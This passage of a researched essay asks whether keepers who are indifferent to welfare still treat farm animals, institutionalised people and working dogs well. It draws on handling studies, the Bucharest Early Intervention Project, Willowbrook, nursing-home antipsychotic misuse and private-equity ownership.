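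If competition holds caring farmers back, a rule that binds all of them should help, because no one loses business by following it. The voluntary agreement of 2010 failed, while national laws in Norway and Sweden largely worked. Imports are the remaining problem, because a farmer who must pay for anaesthetic still competes with foreign farmers who don't have to.

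## Distress that costs the keeper output

If distress lowers an animal's output, even a farmer who cares only about money has a reason to prevent it. A farmer who hits his dairy cows gets less milk, for example, although one who castrates piglets without an anaesthetic may lose nothing. Evidence that distress lowers output is the strongest evidence against the argument about keepers. Most of it comes from research by Paul Hemsworth, Grahame Coleman and their colleagues in Melbourne on stockpeople, the workers who handle farm animals.

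### From a handler's attitude to a cow's milk

Hemsworth's *Impact of human-animal interactions on health & productivity of farm animals* traces lower output back to handlers' beliefs. Handlers who see little value in patting and talking to cows tend to slap and shout at them more. The cows learn to fear people, and because they meet people every day, the fear recurs until the stress becomes chronic and output falls.

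A single fright does little harm. Acharya, Hemsworth and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Animal-Human Interface in Farm Animal Production* that stress hormones such as cortisol help an animal deal with a threat. If the threat persists, cortisol stays high, which suppresses the hormones that control ovulation and sperm production and slows growth by making the body use energy less efficiently. Fear can also reduce milk yield by interfering with the hormone that makes the udder release milk. In some experiments, cows left more milk in the udder when someone who had treated them roughly was nearby, though other experiments found no difference.

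### What surveys of farms found

Researchers usually measure an animal's fear of people by standing still and recording how readily it approaches, or by walking towards it and recording its flight distance, which is how close they get before it moves away.

Breuer, Hemsworth and colleagues (2000), in *Behavioural response to humans and the productivity of commercial dairy cows*, used the first kind of test on 31 Australian dairy farms. Cows gave less milk on farms where they were more afraid, and fear accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in milk yield between farms. *Behavioural responses affecting gilt and sow reproduction* (Hemsworth and Barnett, 1990) describes a study of 19 pig farms in which differences in fear accounted for more than 20 per cent of the variation in how many piglets each sow produced a year.

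More fearful animals tend to produce less, but the link is not always strong. Hemsworth lists nine correlations between fear and output on farms with pigs, dairy cows, meat chickens or laying hens. All nine are negative, but they range from −0.58 to −0.01, and only five are statistically significant. One of the other four comes from a larger study of 66 dairy farms, Hemsworth's *Relationships between human-animal interactions and productivity of commercial dairy cows* (2000). In that study, rough handling went with less milk and more cortisol in the milk, but the link between milk yield and flight distance (how close a person can get before a cow moves away) could have been chance.

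These surveys can't show that fear lowers output. An impatient farmer might hit his cows and also feed them badly, so they would be frightened and give less milk even if fear had no effect on yield. Low yields might also make a farmer impatient. On the 31 dairy farms, handlers' behaviour was related to milk yield but only weakly to the cows' fear.

### What happens when researchers handle animals roughly

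Experiments are better evidence, because the researchers decide which animals get rough treatment. In *The influence of inconsistent handling by humans* (1987), Hemsworth, Barnett and Hansen divided 32 young female pigs into four groups. Whenever a pig approached, the experimenter stroked it if it was in the first group and forced it away if it was in the second. The third group got one unpleasant experience for every five pleasant ones, and the fourth had almost no contact with people. The sessions lasted three minutes and took place three times a week for six weeks.

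| | Pleasant | Minimal contact | Mixed | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time before pig approached a person (seconds) | 10 | 92 | 175 | 160 |
| Growth (grams a day) | 455 | 458 | 420 | 404 |
| Cortisol (ng/ml) | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Each pig in the unpleasant group spent a total of only 54 minutes with the experimenter, yet these pigs grew about 11 per cent more slowly than those he stroked. The pigs in the mixed group were about as wary as those he always forced away, and their cortisol was as high. A handler who is usually kind but sometimes rough may therefore do nearly as much harm as one who is always rough.

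The effects on breeding depend on how long the stress lasts. Acharya and colleagues describe an experiment in which pigs handled roughly from an early age became pregnant less often than pigs handled gently. Pigs with little human contact fell in between, though the sample was small. In another experiment, rough handling began only eight days before the pigs were due to come into heat. It raised their cortisol for at least three hours after each session but had no effect on pregnancy rates.

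In dairy cows, an experiment by Breuer that Hemsworth reports found the following differences:

| | Rough handling | Gentle handling |
|---|---|---|
| Milk (kg a day) | 16.7 | 18.0 |
| Flight distance (metres) | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Lame cows | 48% | 6% |

Hemsworth's 2007 review, *Impact of human-animal interactions on health and productivity of farm animals*, notes that another team, Paterson and Pearce, handled pigs roughly and found no effect on growth or stress hormones. The two teams may have handled the pigs differently. But in five of the six pig experiments Hemsworth lists, rough handling significantly reduced growth or fertility, so it does seem to reduce output, at least when it is regular and continues for weeks.

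### Training the handlers

*The effects of cognitive behavioral intervention on the attitude and behavior* (2002) reports two randomized trials of handler training on commercial dairy farms. The training was meant to change handlers' beliefs about cows as well as their habits.

In the first trial, on 29 farms, trained handlers used fewer slaps and pushes, and their cows let people come closer. But fear didn't fall on 36 per cent of the farms with trained handlers, and milk yield didn't rise significantly overall. Yield was higher on the farms where fear did fall, but those farms weren't a random selection and may have been better run anyway. The second trial, on 94 farms, found a significant increase in milk. Hemsworth reports 580 litres per cow per month with training and 551 without, a gain of about 5 per cent.

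Reduced fear may not explain all of that gain. Training reduced the cows' average flight distance only from 4.5 to 4.2 metres, a much smaller change than in Breuer's experiment. Acharya and colleagues suggest that handlers with better attitudes to animals may also be more satisfied with their jobs and keener to learn, which could raise yields in other ways. The farmer would still get more milk, but the increase would be weaker evidence of how the cows feel.

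Training handlers may benefit pig farmers too. *Improving the attitude and behaviour of stockpersons towards pigs* (Hemsworth, Coleman and Barnett, 1994) reports a two-year trial that 25 farms completed, 13 of them with trained handlers. Hemsworth's 2007 review cites this trial among the studies in which training reduced animals' fear and improved productivity. Hemsworth works at the research centre that developed the training, so trials by other groups would be useful.

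### Distress that output doesn't reveal

The same experiments show that output can fall only a little when an animal's welfare falls a lot. Nearly half of the roughly handled cows in Breuer's experiment were lame, but they still gave 93 per cent as much milk as the others and were well worth keeping. The premise that animals stay useful while distressed therefore still holds, even when distress clearly reduces output.

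Breeding is no more sensitive to stress. Acharya and colleagues write that it takes considerable stress to suppress reproduction, because it is such an important function. A sow who has a normal litter may therefore still have been under a good deal of stress. Hemsworth and Barnett add that some stress does no harm to production, and that a short burst may even bring forward puberty in young pigs. A farmer who looks only at output has no reason to prevent stress that doesn't reduce it.

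In an experiment with veal calves, 36 per cent of those handled in the ordinary way had ulcers, while none of those handled gently did. Yet the two groups grew at almost the same rate, 1.21 and 1.19 kg a day. The gently handled calves had more stored energy in their muscles, which may have improved the meat and might have given a farmer a reason to handle calves gently. But a farmer paid by weight would have had no financial reason to prevent the ulcers.

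Even when distress reduces output, a farmer who gives his cows' welfare no weight will prevent it only if prevention costs less than the loss. Suppose that milk sells for 40 cents a kilogram and that gentle handling yields another 1.3 kg per cow per day, as in Breuer's experiment. On a farm with 100 cows, the extra milk is worth $52 a day. If labor costs $25 an hour, gentle handling is profitable when it takes one more hour of work a day, but not when it takes three. In the second case, the farmer will keep hitting the cows unless treating the lame ones costs him more than the $23 a day he saves.

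The keeper could also reduce the animals' fear by having less contact with them, without being kind to them. *Review of human-animal interactions and their impact on animal productivity and welfare* cites a study of 24 meat-chicken farms in which the links between handlers, fear and output were weaker than on pig and dairy farms. One explanation is that each worker looks after a huge number of chickens and rarely touches any of them. This may make the chickens less afraid of people, but it does not reduce crowding.

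### Ignorance and the keeper's optimum

Many farmers allowed rough handling, perhaps because it is habitual and any money it loses is hard to see. On farms without training, 77 per cent of handlers' physical contacts with cows were negative, and training reduced this to 47 per cent. Hemsworth's *Human–animal interactions in livestock production* describes much of this behaviour as routine and sometimes habitual. A handler who slaps a cow sees her move, but he doesn't see the milk she would have given otherwise, and he can't easily compare his herd with an identical one that nobody hits. Coleman and Hemsworth's *Training to improve stockperson beliefs and behaviour towards livestock enhances welfare* (2014) says that the livestock industries probably still don't fully appreciate how handlers affect animals. Botheras's *Impact of Human-Animal Interactions on Farm Animal Behavior, Welfare, and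 Productivity* says that training can raise milk yield by up to 5 per cent without new equipment, but that farmers have generally ignored it.

This suffering comes from ignorance. It harms both the cow and the farmer, who would stop causing it if he understood what it cost him and could change his workers' habits. Other suffering would continue even if he knew everything about his animals, because preventing it would cost him more than it earned. This is suffering at the keeper's optimum, the point where no change in how he treats the animals would increase his profit.

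It can be hard to tell which kind we are looking at. In an experiment Hemsworth and Barnett describe, gilts (young female pigs that haven't yet had a litter) had more cortisol in their blood when each had only one square metre of floor. Farm workers also noticed less often that they were in heat, so only 77 per cent mated, compared with 85 per cent at two square metres and 97 per cent at three. In a survey of 33 pig farms in the Australian state of Victoria, more than half often gave gilts less than 1.5 square metres each. Hemsworth and Barnett see an opportunity for farmers to improve breeding by giving the pigs more space.

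But crowding can be more profitable even though it lowers each gilt's chance of mating. To get 100 mated gilts, a farmer needs about 103 gilts and 309 square metres of floor at three square metres each, or about 130 gilts and 130 square metres at one square metre each. Crowding is more profitable if the 27 extra gilts cost less than the 179 square metres of floor it saves. (This calculation leaves out pregnancy rates and litter sizes, which Hemsworth and Barnett suspect crowding would also reduce.) Some of the farmers in the survey may have been making a mistake, while others may have chosen what a farmer who cared only about profit would choose.

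Hunger in breeding animals is a clearer case. People have bred meat chickens and pigs to grow fast, so the parents have large appetites too. EMA and EFSA, the EU's medicines and food safety agencies, explain in a joint opinion on reducing antibiotic use on farms that breeding chickens and pregnant sows would grow too large and develop health problems if they ate as much as they wanted. Farmers therefore limit their food, which can leave them chronically hungry. A farmer who fully understood their hunger would still not feed them as much as they wanted, because that would cost more and make them less healthy. He could switch to a slower-growing breed, but he would then get less meat, so needing the animals to be productive doesn't always protect them even from hunger.

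A more capable keeper would therefore treat animals better in some ways. It would notice that fear was reducing its cows' milk yield and stop frightening them, as a good farmer does now. It would have no such reason to feed the hungry sows, give piglets an anaesthetic that doesn't pay for itself, or give the gilts more room if floor space was expensive. We can't tell from the training trials how much of farm animals' distress comes from their keepers' ignorance, so we can't say how much of it such a keeper would remove.

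Greater knowledge could also make some animals worse off. A farmer might stroke his pigs because he believes contented pigs grow faster. In the 1987 experiment, the pigs the experimenter stroked came up to people within ten seconds, but they grew no faster than the pigs he left alone. A farmer who cared only about growth would stop stroking his pigs after reading those results.

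## People kept in institutions indifferent to their welfare

A cow that fears her handler gives less milk, so her fear costs the farmer money. A resident's distress costs an American nursing home much less, because the home earns a fixed sum for each day the resident stays. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) explain in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* that this sum doesn't depend on the quality of care. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays about $209 a day, and an extra day of care costs the home about $160, so the home makes about $49 a day whether the resident is content or miserable.

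People rarely set up an orphanage or a nursing home purely to exploit its residents, and laws, inspectors and relatives give residents some protection. But an organisation can be indifferent to how its residents feel even if its staff care. This happens when its funding and its managers' careers depend on costs, order or how many residents survive, rather than on anything that reflects how residents feel.

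An institution that is indifferent to people's welfare will tend to neglect them. The University of Queensland's *Understanding the Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety* (2021) quotes the child of an Australian man who fell repeatedly in his care home and eventually turned out to have a broken ankle. The home kept such poor records that the family will never know how many times he fell or how long he lay on the floor. Warehousing is a form of routine neglect in which an institution feeds, washes and shelters people but gives them nothing to do and nobody to be attached to.

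### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

From 1966, Romania's communist government restricted abortion and contraception to raise the birth rate, and many parents who couldn't support their children left them in state institutions. These kept the children alive but gave them little else. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* describes few caregivers for many children, a rigid timetable, and long periods alone as typical of many such institutions. The psychologist Nathan Fox, who helped lead the research behind the paper, remembered how quiet the infants' room was, probably because the babies had learned that nobody came when they cried.

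In 2001 the researchers recruited 136 children, 22 months old on average, from Bucharest's six institutions for young children. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* explains that they left out children with serious conditions such as genetic syndromes, then drew names from a hat to decide who would go to foster care. Half the children went to foster families whom the researchers had found and trained. The other half stayed in the institutions, as almost all of them would have without the study, since Romania had hardly any foster care. The researchers also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

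The children were assigned to the two groups by lot, and *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the groups had similar heights, weights, head sizes and developmental scores at the start. Later differences between them therefore probably come from the care they received afterwards, rather than from illness, poverty or poor care before they entered the orphanage.

The project's leaders published their main early findings between 2007 and 2010. At four and a half, the foster children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for those who had stayed in institutions and 109 for children who had always lived with families. At three and a half, 49 per cent of the foster children and 18 per cent of the institutional group were securely attached to their main caregiver, meaning roughly that they went to her for comfort and could then return to playing. At four and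 a half, 22 per cent of the foster children had an anxiety or depressive disorder, compared with 44 per cent of the institutional group.

A low IQ doesn't show that a child is unhappy, but anxiety and depression are much closer to the suffering that the argument about keepers predicts. Human infants can't survive alone, so it makes sense that they evolved a strong need for a particular person who responds to them. The institutions fed the children but didn't meet this need, much as a fur farmer feeds a mink but gives her nowhere to swim.

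The trial probably understates the harm of staying in an institution, because the researchers let children in both groups move whenever another placement came up. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, the children had spent between 4 and 100 per cent of their lives in institutions. Many of those in the institutional group had left by then. However, the foster parents had unusual training and support, so the trial compares institutional care with very good care, not with the average family.

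Some of the benefits lasted. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues found in 2022 that the foster group still scored about nine IQ points higher at 16 to 18 and was less irritable at 16. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* describes a follow-up at age 12 that measured traits such as a lack of guilt or empathy. Children from the institutional group were 7.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off, though the groups' average scores didn't differ significantly. In boys, the benefit of foster care seemed to come partly from how caregivers had responded to their distress at three and a half, and not from the caregivers' warmth.

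Foster care didn't undo all the effects of institutional care or improve every measure of health. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* reports that the foster children's cognitive scores remained significantly below those of children from the community. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, published in 2026, reports that at about age 22, people from the foster group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than those from the institutional group.

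The review *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment* found some risk of bias in all six reports it assessed from the project. For example, adults who answered questions about a child's behaviour usually knew where the child lived. The researchers also lost touch with some of the children, and only 89 of the original 136 took a language test at about 18 (*Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability*). These problems make the later results less certain but are unlikely to explain the large early differences in attachment and mental health.

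### Willowbrook

Willowbrook State School in New York housed children and adults with intellectual disabilities. The state built it for about 4,000 people, but by the mid-1960s about 6,000 lived there. Senator Robert Kennedy visited in 1965 and compared it to a snake pit. In 1972 the television reporter Geraldo Rivera filmed residents lying naked on the floors of dark wards, some of them covered in their own faeces.

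A doctor told Rivera that attendants had about three minutes to feed each child, when a child needed 20 or 30, and that children died of pneumonia as a result. This could happen without any attendant wishing a child harm, because the attendants had to divide their time among so many children. Researchers also used the school to study hepatitis, and deliberately infected some of the children with it.

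Willowbrook had no similar group living elsewhere for comparison, as the Bucharest trial did, so we can't tell how much of the residents' misery came from the institution. But the case shows how long such conditions can last when the people who suffer from them can't impose consequences on anyone else. Kennedy's visit changed little. After Rivera's broadcast, parents sued the state, which agreed in 1975 to improve conditions and move most residents into smaller homes. Willowbrook closed in 1987.

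### Sedating people for the convenience of staff

Antipsychotic drugs treat illnesses such as schizophrenia, but can also sedate people. American regulators haven't approved them for dementia and warn that they may increase the risk of death in older people who have it. Giving someone such a drug to make work easier for staff rather than to treat a medical symptom is called chemical restraint, and American rules forbid it in nursing homes that take public insurance.

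Some US nursing homes still misuse antipsychotics. In March 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published *Nursing Homes' Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents*, a review of inspections at 40 homes. A home in Virginia drugged a woman with dementia because she yelled at night. Her family said she got upset when staff took a long time to answer her call light. The same home drugged a man who kept trying to get back into bed after staff had put him in his wheelchair. A home in Pennsylvania gave antipsychotics to a woman over 100 years old who carried dolls and talked happily about her babies.

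Some staff were frank about their reasons. One director of nursing called medication the "fastest and easiest" approach, and a nurse in Louisiana explained an extra nightly dose by saying staff wanted to "keep it smooth sailing". The inspector general chose these 40 inspections deliberately, so we can't use them to estimate how common such cases are.

Human Rights Watch (2018) estimated that American nursing homes gave antipsychotics to more than 179,000 people a week who had no appropriate diagnosis. The estimate doesn't show why they were given the drugs, and some may have been in severe distress that a doctor was trying to relieve. *Neglect*, the 2019 interim report of Australia's Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, found a "significant over-reliance on chemical restraint". The commission's final report called for a system built around older people's needs "instead of the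 funding requirements of aged care providers", as Human Rights Watch (2021) noted. Inspectors found chemical restraint in more than 150 Australian facilities in the year to June 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2022). Australia has since brought in a new Aged Care Act and new rules, which the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission enforces.

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, reports in *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* that the share of long-stay residents in American nursing homes taking an antipsychotic fell from 23.9 per cent in late 2011 to 14.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. The figures exclude residents with schizophrenia and two other conditions for which doctors may have good reason to prescribe the drugs.

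This exclusion let nursing homes improve their figures, which count towards their public star ratings, without changing how they treated residents. A second report by the inspector general, *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia to Mask the Misuse of Antipsychotic Drugs* (2026), found that some homes had falsely diagnosed residents with schizophrenia. A home that cares about its rating but not its residents gains as much from a false diagnosis as from stopping the drugs.

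In January 2026, CMS began publishing a new antipsychotic measure that checks nursing homes' own records against insurance claims, according to its *MDS 3.0 QM User's Manual Version 18 Errata* (2026). Provider Magazine's *Understanding the Long Stay Antipsychotic Quality Measure* quotes the agency's estimate that the change would raise the national figure from 14.64 to 16.98 per cent. The old method therefore missed about one in seven of the residents the new one counts. The error is substantial but much smaller than the fall since 2011, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

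The consultancy Manatt objects in *Assessing the Impact of the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure* that even the new measure doesn't separate appropriate from inappropriate antipsychotic use. An advocacy group funded the paper, but the point is correct. CMS doesn't expect the figure to reach zero.

### Removing the complaint and leaving the cause

A resident who shouts takes up staff time and disturbs other people. Staff can put up with the noise, find out what she needs, or sedate her. Gupta and colleagues' figures imply that nursing assistants earn about $14 an hour, so half an hour of extra attention a day costs the home about $7. If sedation costs less, an owner who does not care about her welfare will prefer to sedate her.

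Once a resident is quiet, she no longer causes the home trouble, but whatever upset her may continue. The woman in Virginia still had to wait for someone to answer her call light. Another resident in the inspector general's review became more agitated, and his doctor raised his dose of antipsychotics before anyone discovered that he had pneumonia. After a hospital treated the pneumonia, he came back much improved, even singing, but the home never reconsidered the higher dose.

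Docking a pig's tail is similar, because it reduces biting without removing the cause. But the drugs may do more than docking, since they act on the brain, and someone under heavy sedation may feel less of everything. The American Psychiatric Association accepts them in some cases where dementia causes the patient significant distress. We can't assume that every sedated resident is suffering. But once a resident is sedated, we can't tell from her silence whether she is suffering, and an indifferent keeper has no reason to find out.

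Chemical restraint therefore weakens one of the main reasons to hope that an indifferent keeper would treat people tolerably. In the earlier worked example, a farm lost output as the hen's distress grew, so the keeper stopped at a welfare of −10. If he could prevent that loss at little expense without relieving the distress, he would go back to −20. Human beings are especially good at making their distress a problem for others, by shouting, refusing to cooperate or calling a lawyer, but a keeper who can suppress this behavior with drugs doesn't have to deal with its cause.

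### What happens when owners want more profit

Private-equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually sell them within three to seven years. Their managers keep about a fifth of the profits, so they have stronger reasons than most owners to raise profits quickly. Gupta and colleagues studied what happened to patients when private-equity firms bought 1,674 American nursing homes. They compared these homes only with other for-profit homes, so they tested the effect of a stronger profit motive rather than the difference between for-profit and charitable homes.

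Private-equity firms choose which homes to buy, so comparing death rates at the two kinds of home isn't enough to show the effect of their ownership. The researchers therefore compared how each home changed after its sale with how other homes changed over the same years. They also found that homes took in healthier patients after a sale, which would make the new owners' care look better than it was.

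To deal with this, they used the fact that people tend to choose a nursing home near where they live. For each of 4.2 million Medicare patients, they compared the distance to the closest private-equity home with the distance to the closest other home. Patients who lived relatively near a private-equity home were much like the rest in age and illness, but 24 per cent of them went to one, compared with 4 per cent of the others. If more of them also died after a home near them changed hands, the new owners are probably the reason.

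On this method, going to a private-equity home raised a patient's risk of dying during the stay or the next 90 days by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 18 per cent. That is a relative increase of about 11 per cent, though the plausible range is about 3 to 18 per cent. The researchers estimate that this caused 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years. A simpler comparison that didn't use distance found a relative increase of only 2 per cent.

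Changes in staffing may explain part of the rise in deaths. After a sale, nursing assistants and licensed practical nurses, who do most of the daily care, spent about 3 per cent less time on each patient, while registered nurses spent about 10 per cent more. The new owners cut the care that was easier to cut, since regulators watch registered nurses closely and a home needs them to qualify for Medicare payments. Deaths rose proportionally more among the less sick patients, who may depend more on help with using the toilet and keeping clean. Meanwhile, the homes' interest payments more than tripled and their rents rose by about 77 per cent.

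Most of these patients stayed for less than a month, so many of the extra deaths may have come after the home had received its last payment. But a death rate doesn't measure suffering, and the evidence on how patients felt is weaker. Patients reported increasing pain about 8 per cent more often under the distance method, though that difference could be due to chance. Pressure sores didn't increase.

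The evidence on sedation is also weak, and much weaker than the evidence on deaths. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021), estimated that going to a private-equity home made a patient 50 per cent more likely to take antipsychotics. The researchers suggested that homes might be using drugs in place of nurses. Their 2023 revision covers only for-profit homes and doesn't include this estimate among its main results. In its raw averages, 9 per cent of patients in private-equity homes took antipsychotics, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere. These averages don't refute the earlier estimate, because they don't adjust for differences between patients.

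The study fits the prediction that optimizing harder for an incomplete objective harms whatever the objective omits. But the harm was uneven, since some patients were no worse off in private-equity homes and a few may have done slightly better.

### Caring staff, poverty and illness

Many people who work in institutions care about the residents, including some in the inspector general's review. One nurse found that a 102-year-old woman stopped resisting when someone explained why they were changing her. Staff at the home knew that another woman hated the shower spray and was much calmer when they poured water over her from a cup. Both women still got antipsychotics, and nobody added the cup to the second woman's care plan. Kind staff make a difference, but they often don't decide how many people work a shift or what counts as good work. A keeper without such staff might treat people worse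 than these homes did.

Poverty and understaffing are harder to rule out as causes. A psychiatrist told inspectors that one resident would do fine without his injections, but that the staff didn't have the manpower to deal with his behaviour. Romania was poor, and a government that cared about its orphans might still have given them too few caregivers. The Bucharest trial shows how institutional care affects children, but not whether indifference or poverty was to blame for that care, because it compared two kinds of care rather than two attitudes.

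A shortage of money is a less convincing excuse for understaffing in the homes owned by private equity. Gupta and colleagues found no fall in overall revenue, and the homes spent more on interest and rent while giving patients less time with nursing assistants. The understaffing was therefore at least partly a choice about how to spend money.

Residents' own illnesses cause some of their distress. Dementia can be frightening even in the best homes, so we can't blame a home for all the shouting in it. Illness is a weak explanation for the Bucharest results, because the study chose at random who stayed, and for the finding on deaths, because the distance method compares similar patients. It is a much stronger objection to the Willowbrook evidence and to using the number of people on antipsychotics as a direct measure of suffering.

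In the 1970s the psychologist Barbara Tizard studied British residential nurseries that had plenty of toys, books and staff. The children developed roughly average intelligence, so living in an institution doesn't by itself stunt intellectual development. But staff changed constantly and avoided close relationships with the children, and many of the children had no deep attachment to anyone.

This evidence doesn't show that the residents' lives were worse than neutral. More than half of the children who stayed in the Bucharest institutions had no anxiety or depressive disorder at age four and a half, and most nursing-home residents don't take antipsychotics. But there is strong evidence that these institutions caused avoidable suffering. It is strongest for the young children, because the institutions kept them alive but gave them no one to bond with.

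Outsiders can protect residents when they can see how residents are treated and do something about it. Gupta and colleagues cite research that found private-equity ownership increased nurse availability where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. Competition may help residents if their families can tell good care from bad and move them, although it pushes pig farmers to cut spending on welfare. Residents with no visitors have to rely on inspectors to notice bad care. In Human Rights Watch's *They Want Docile*, Laurel Cline visits her 88-year-old mother twice a day because she fears that the short-staffed home would otherwise not feed, turn or change her. She also persuaded the home to stop giving her mother antipsychotics.

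## Animals kept for use whose lives went reasonably well

Some animals kept for use seem to live well, though such animals should tend to have bad lives if the argument about keepers is right. Sheepdogs, for example, spend their working hours herding sheep, and guide dogs live in their owners' homes. If usefulness alone protects these animals, the argument is wrong about them and perhaps about many others. But they are not evidence against it if they do well because people are fond of them.

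### Herding dogs

A herding dog's work lets it do what it is most driven to do, unlike a mink's life in a cage. *The Perceived Value of Behavioural Traits in Australian Livestock Herding Dogs Varies* describes herding as a stylised form of dogs' hunting behaviour, and says that a dog needs natural instinct and regular practice to do it well. Even a farmer who did not care about the dog's welfare would therefore have to let it chase sheep.

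Arnott, Early and colleagues (2014) surveyed 812 owners for *Estimating the Economic Value of Australian Stock Herding Dogs*. In the busiest weeks, a typical dog worked about five hours a day, five days a week. Owners' most recently retired dogs had typically worked until age ten, a long career for such hard exercise, though this figure excludes dogs that failed their training.

For *TeamMate* (Isaksen, Linney and colleagues, 2020), vets examined 641 working farm dogs in New Zealand. They found something abnormal in 74 per cent, but that figure includes old scars and worn teeth. Lameness is a better sign of pain, and about one dog in eight was lame when it trotted. Nearly half the dogs had no bedding in their kennels, and only 14 per cent of the kennels checked had insulation. Some dogs reject bedding, but these conditions are also roughly what we would expect from a keeper who provides what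 the work requires and economises on the rest.

These figures don't measure how the dogs feel, and the best evidence that they enjoy herding is that they stay keen on it. In a follow-up to the New Zealand study, Isaksen, Linney and colleagues (2021) describe farm dogs as highly motivated to work even in old age, and mention owners who let an old dog tag along. But a dog might be keen to work because the rest of its day is dull. The job guarantees the dog some hours of doing what it wants, and how it spends the rest depends on the owner. Even in the busiest weeks, a dog that works 25 hours has 143 left over, and about a quarter of the New Zealand dogs had a kennel with a chain instead of a run.

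### Guide dogs

Guide dogs have better conditions when they aren't working. According to Guide Dogs UK's *guide dog facts*, a puppy grows up in a volunteer's home, starts formal training at about 14 months and joins its owner at about two years old. From then on it spends more time as a family dog than as a guide.

*A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors* reports that about 70 per cent of the charity's qualified dogs work until a healthy retirement. The charity withdraws 14 per cent for health reasons and 16 per cent for behaviour. These figures cover only dogs that qualified, and therefore dogs whose temperament suits the work. *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models* reports that 50 to 70 per cent of candidates for working roles often fail, and that poorly suited dogs may find the training stressful.

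Guide Dogs UK spends £77,000 on breeding, raising and training each dog, and another £25,000 on supporting the partnership between the dog and its owner. A frightened or lame dog can't guide anyone safely, so even an organisation that didn't care about dogs would look after such an expensive one. But Guide Dogs UK does care about its dogs, and it depends entirely on donations from people who would presumably object if it treated them badly. We therefore can't tell from these dogs how well an indifferent keeper would treat them.

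### Rollin's account of husbandry

The philosopher Bernard Rollin thought that farmers' self-interest used to protect farm animals in general. Rollin (2011) writes in *Animal Rights as a Mainstream Phenomenon* that a traditional farmer put his animals in the surroundings that best suited their nature and added what nature didn't reliably provide, such as food in a famine, protection from predators and help with giving birth. An animal in the wrong surroundings fell ill or produced little, so the farmer did well "if and only if the animals did well". In Rollin's view, society needed laws only against sadism and gross neglect, because self-interest prevented other mistreatment.

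In Rollin's account, technology broke the link between welfare and output after the Second World War. A nineteenth-century farmer who put 100,000 caged hens in one building would have lost them all to disease within a month. Vaccines, antibiotics and ventilation now keep such hens alive and laying. Rollin calls these inventions "technological sanders" because they let farmers force animals into conditions that don't suit them, like square pegs into round holes. The animals still suffer, but in ways that no longer reduce output.

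Cattle on open range graze, walk and live in herds, and a rancher who didn't care about them would still leave them there as long as grass was the cheapest feed. The same reasoning applies to herded reindeer and to sheep on hills too poor to plough. But in a hard winter, an indifferent owner would bring hay only to animals worth more than the hay.

Rollin's best story about ranchers is about care, not self-interest. One year many calves in Colorado had scours, a diarrhoeal disease. All of the half-dozen ranchers Rollin talked to had spent more on treatment than the calves were worth. One said this was part of his bargain with the animal. A rancher who cared only about money would have stopped treatment earlier, and some of the calves would presumably have died.

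Rollin contrasts these ranchers with a large pig company where a colleague's son-in-law worked. The company's policy was to kill sick pigs with a blow to the head rather than treat them individually. When some pigs fell ill, the son-in-law cured them on his own time, with his own medicine. The managers fired him, and took him back only when he proved that he had spent none of the company's money. The anecdote is second-hand, but it shows indifference in practice, since the managers didn't object to the pigs' recovery but wouldn't pay for it.

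Rollin also overstates how closely the farmer's interests once matched the animals'. In The Christian Century, he says that any harm to an animal harmed the producer. But farmers castrated animals long before they had antibiotics, and an ox can pull a plough well once the wound has healed. Traditional farmers could profit from an animal's discomfort, though in fewer ways than modern farmers can.

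### Five possible reasons

When a useful animal lives well, at least one of these is usually the reason:

1. The work requires a healthy animal that behaves naturally.
2. The individual is expensive to replace.
3. The cheapest way to keep the animal happens to resemble the conditions it evolved in.
4. The keeper is fond of it.
5. Law or custom protects it.

A completely indifferent keeper feels no fondness for an animal, but the law can still protect it, as it does piglets in Norway, as long as someone with power over the keeper cares. Working horses needed such protection even though they were about as useful as animals have ever been. According to Chicago Public Library's *Horses Go Out of Business*, the humane society movement arose in response to their maltreatment.

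The other three reasons can apply to an indifferent keeper, but only while he has no cheaper option. A farmer needs a dog's instincts until a motorbike or a drone can move the sheep for less. Cattle stay on the range until feeding them another diet is more profitable. In feedlots, they eat mostly grain and some develop liver abscesses, but Rollin says the diet still maximises the feedlot's overall efficiency.

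The expense of replacing an animal protects it less than we might expect. Arnott and colleagues estimate that a herding dog does work worth AU$40,000 over its lifetime and costs its owner AU$7,763. But when they asked owners the most they would spend to get their best dog back to work after an illness or injury, the typical answer was between AU$1,001 and AU$2,000. The researchers conclude that owners underestimate what their dogs are worth, and hope better information will improve the dogs' care.

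But a farmer who loses a dog can get another, so he doesn't lose AU$40,000. On the survey's figures, a new dog costs about AU$250 to buy, AU$240 in training time and AU$600 to keep for the year that training takes. Including AU$273 spent on dogs that fail, the total is about AU$1,360, close to what owners say they would pay a vet. The farmer also loses about AU$4,000 of work in that year unless his other dogs can cover it, and the typical owner in the survey has three. So the owners may not be making a mistake. The 12 per cent who would pay more than AU$5,000 either have an exceptional dog or are fond of it.

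### Horses that were just as useful

Rollin (2018), in *On biotechnology and animal welfare*, extends his thesis to animals kept for "locomotion and power". Horses are one example, and nineteenth-century cities depended on them. In 1881, American street railways alone had 100,000 horses, according to Miami University Libraries' *Horsecars* (2013). The cars stopped constantly, and the horses had to get them moving again each time.

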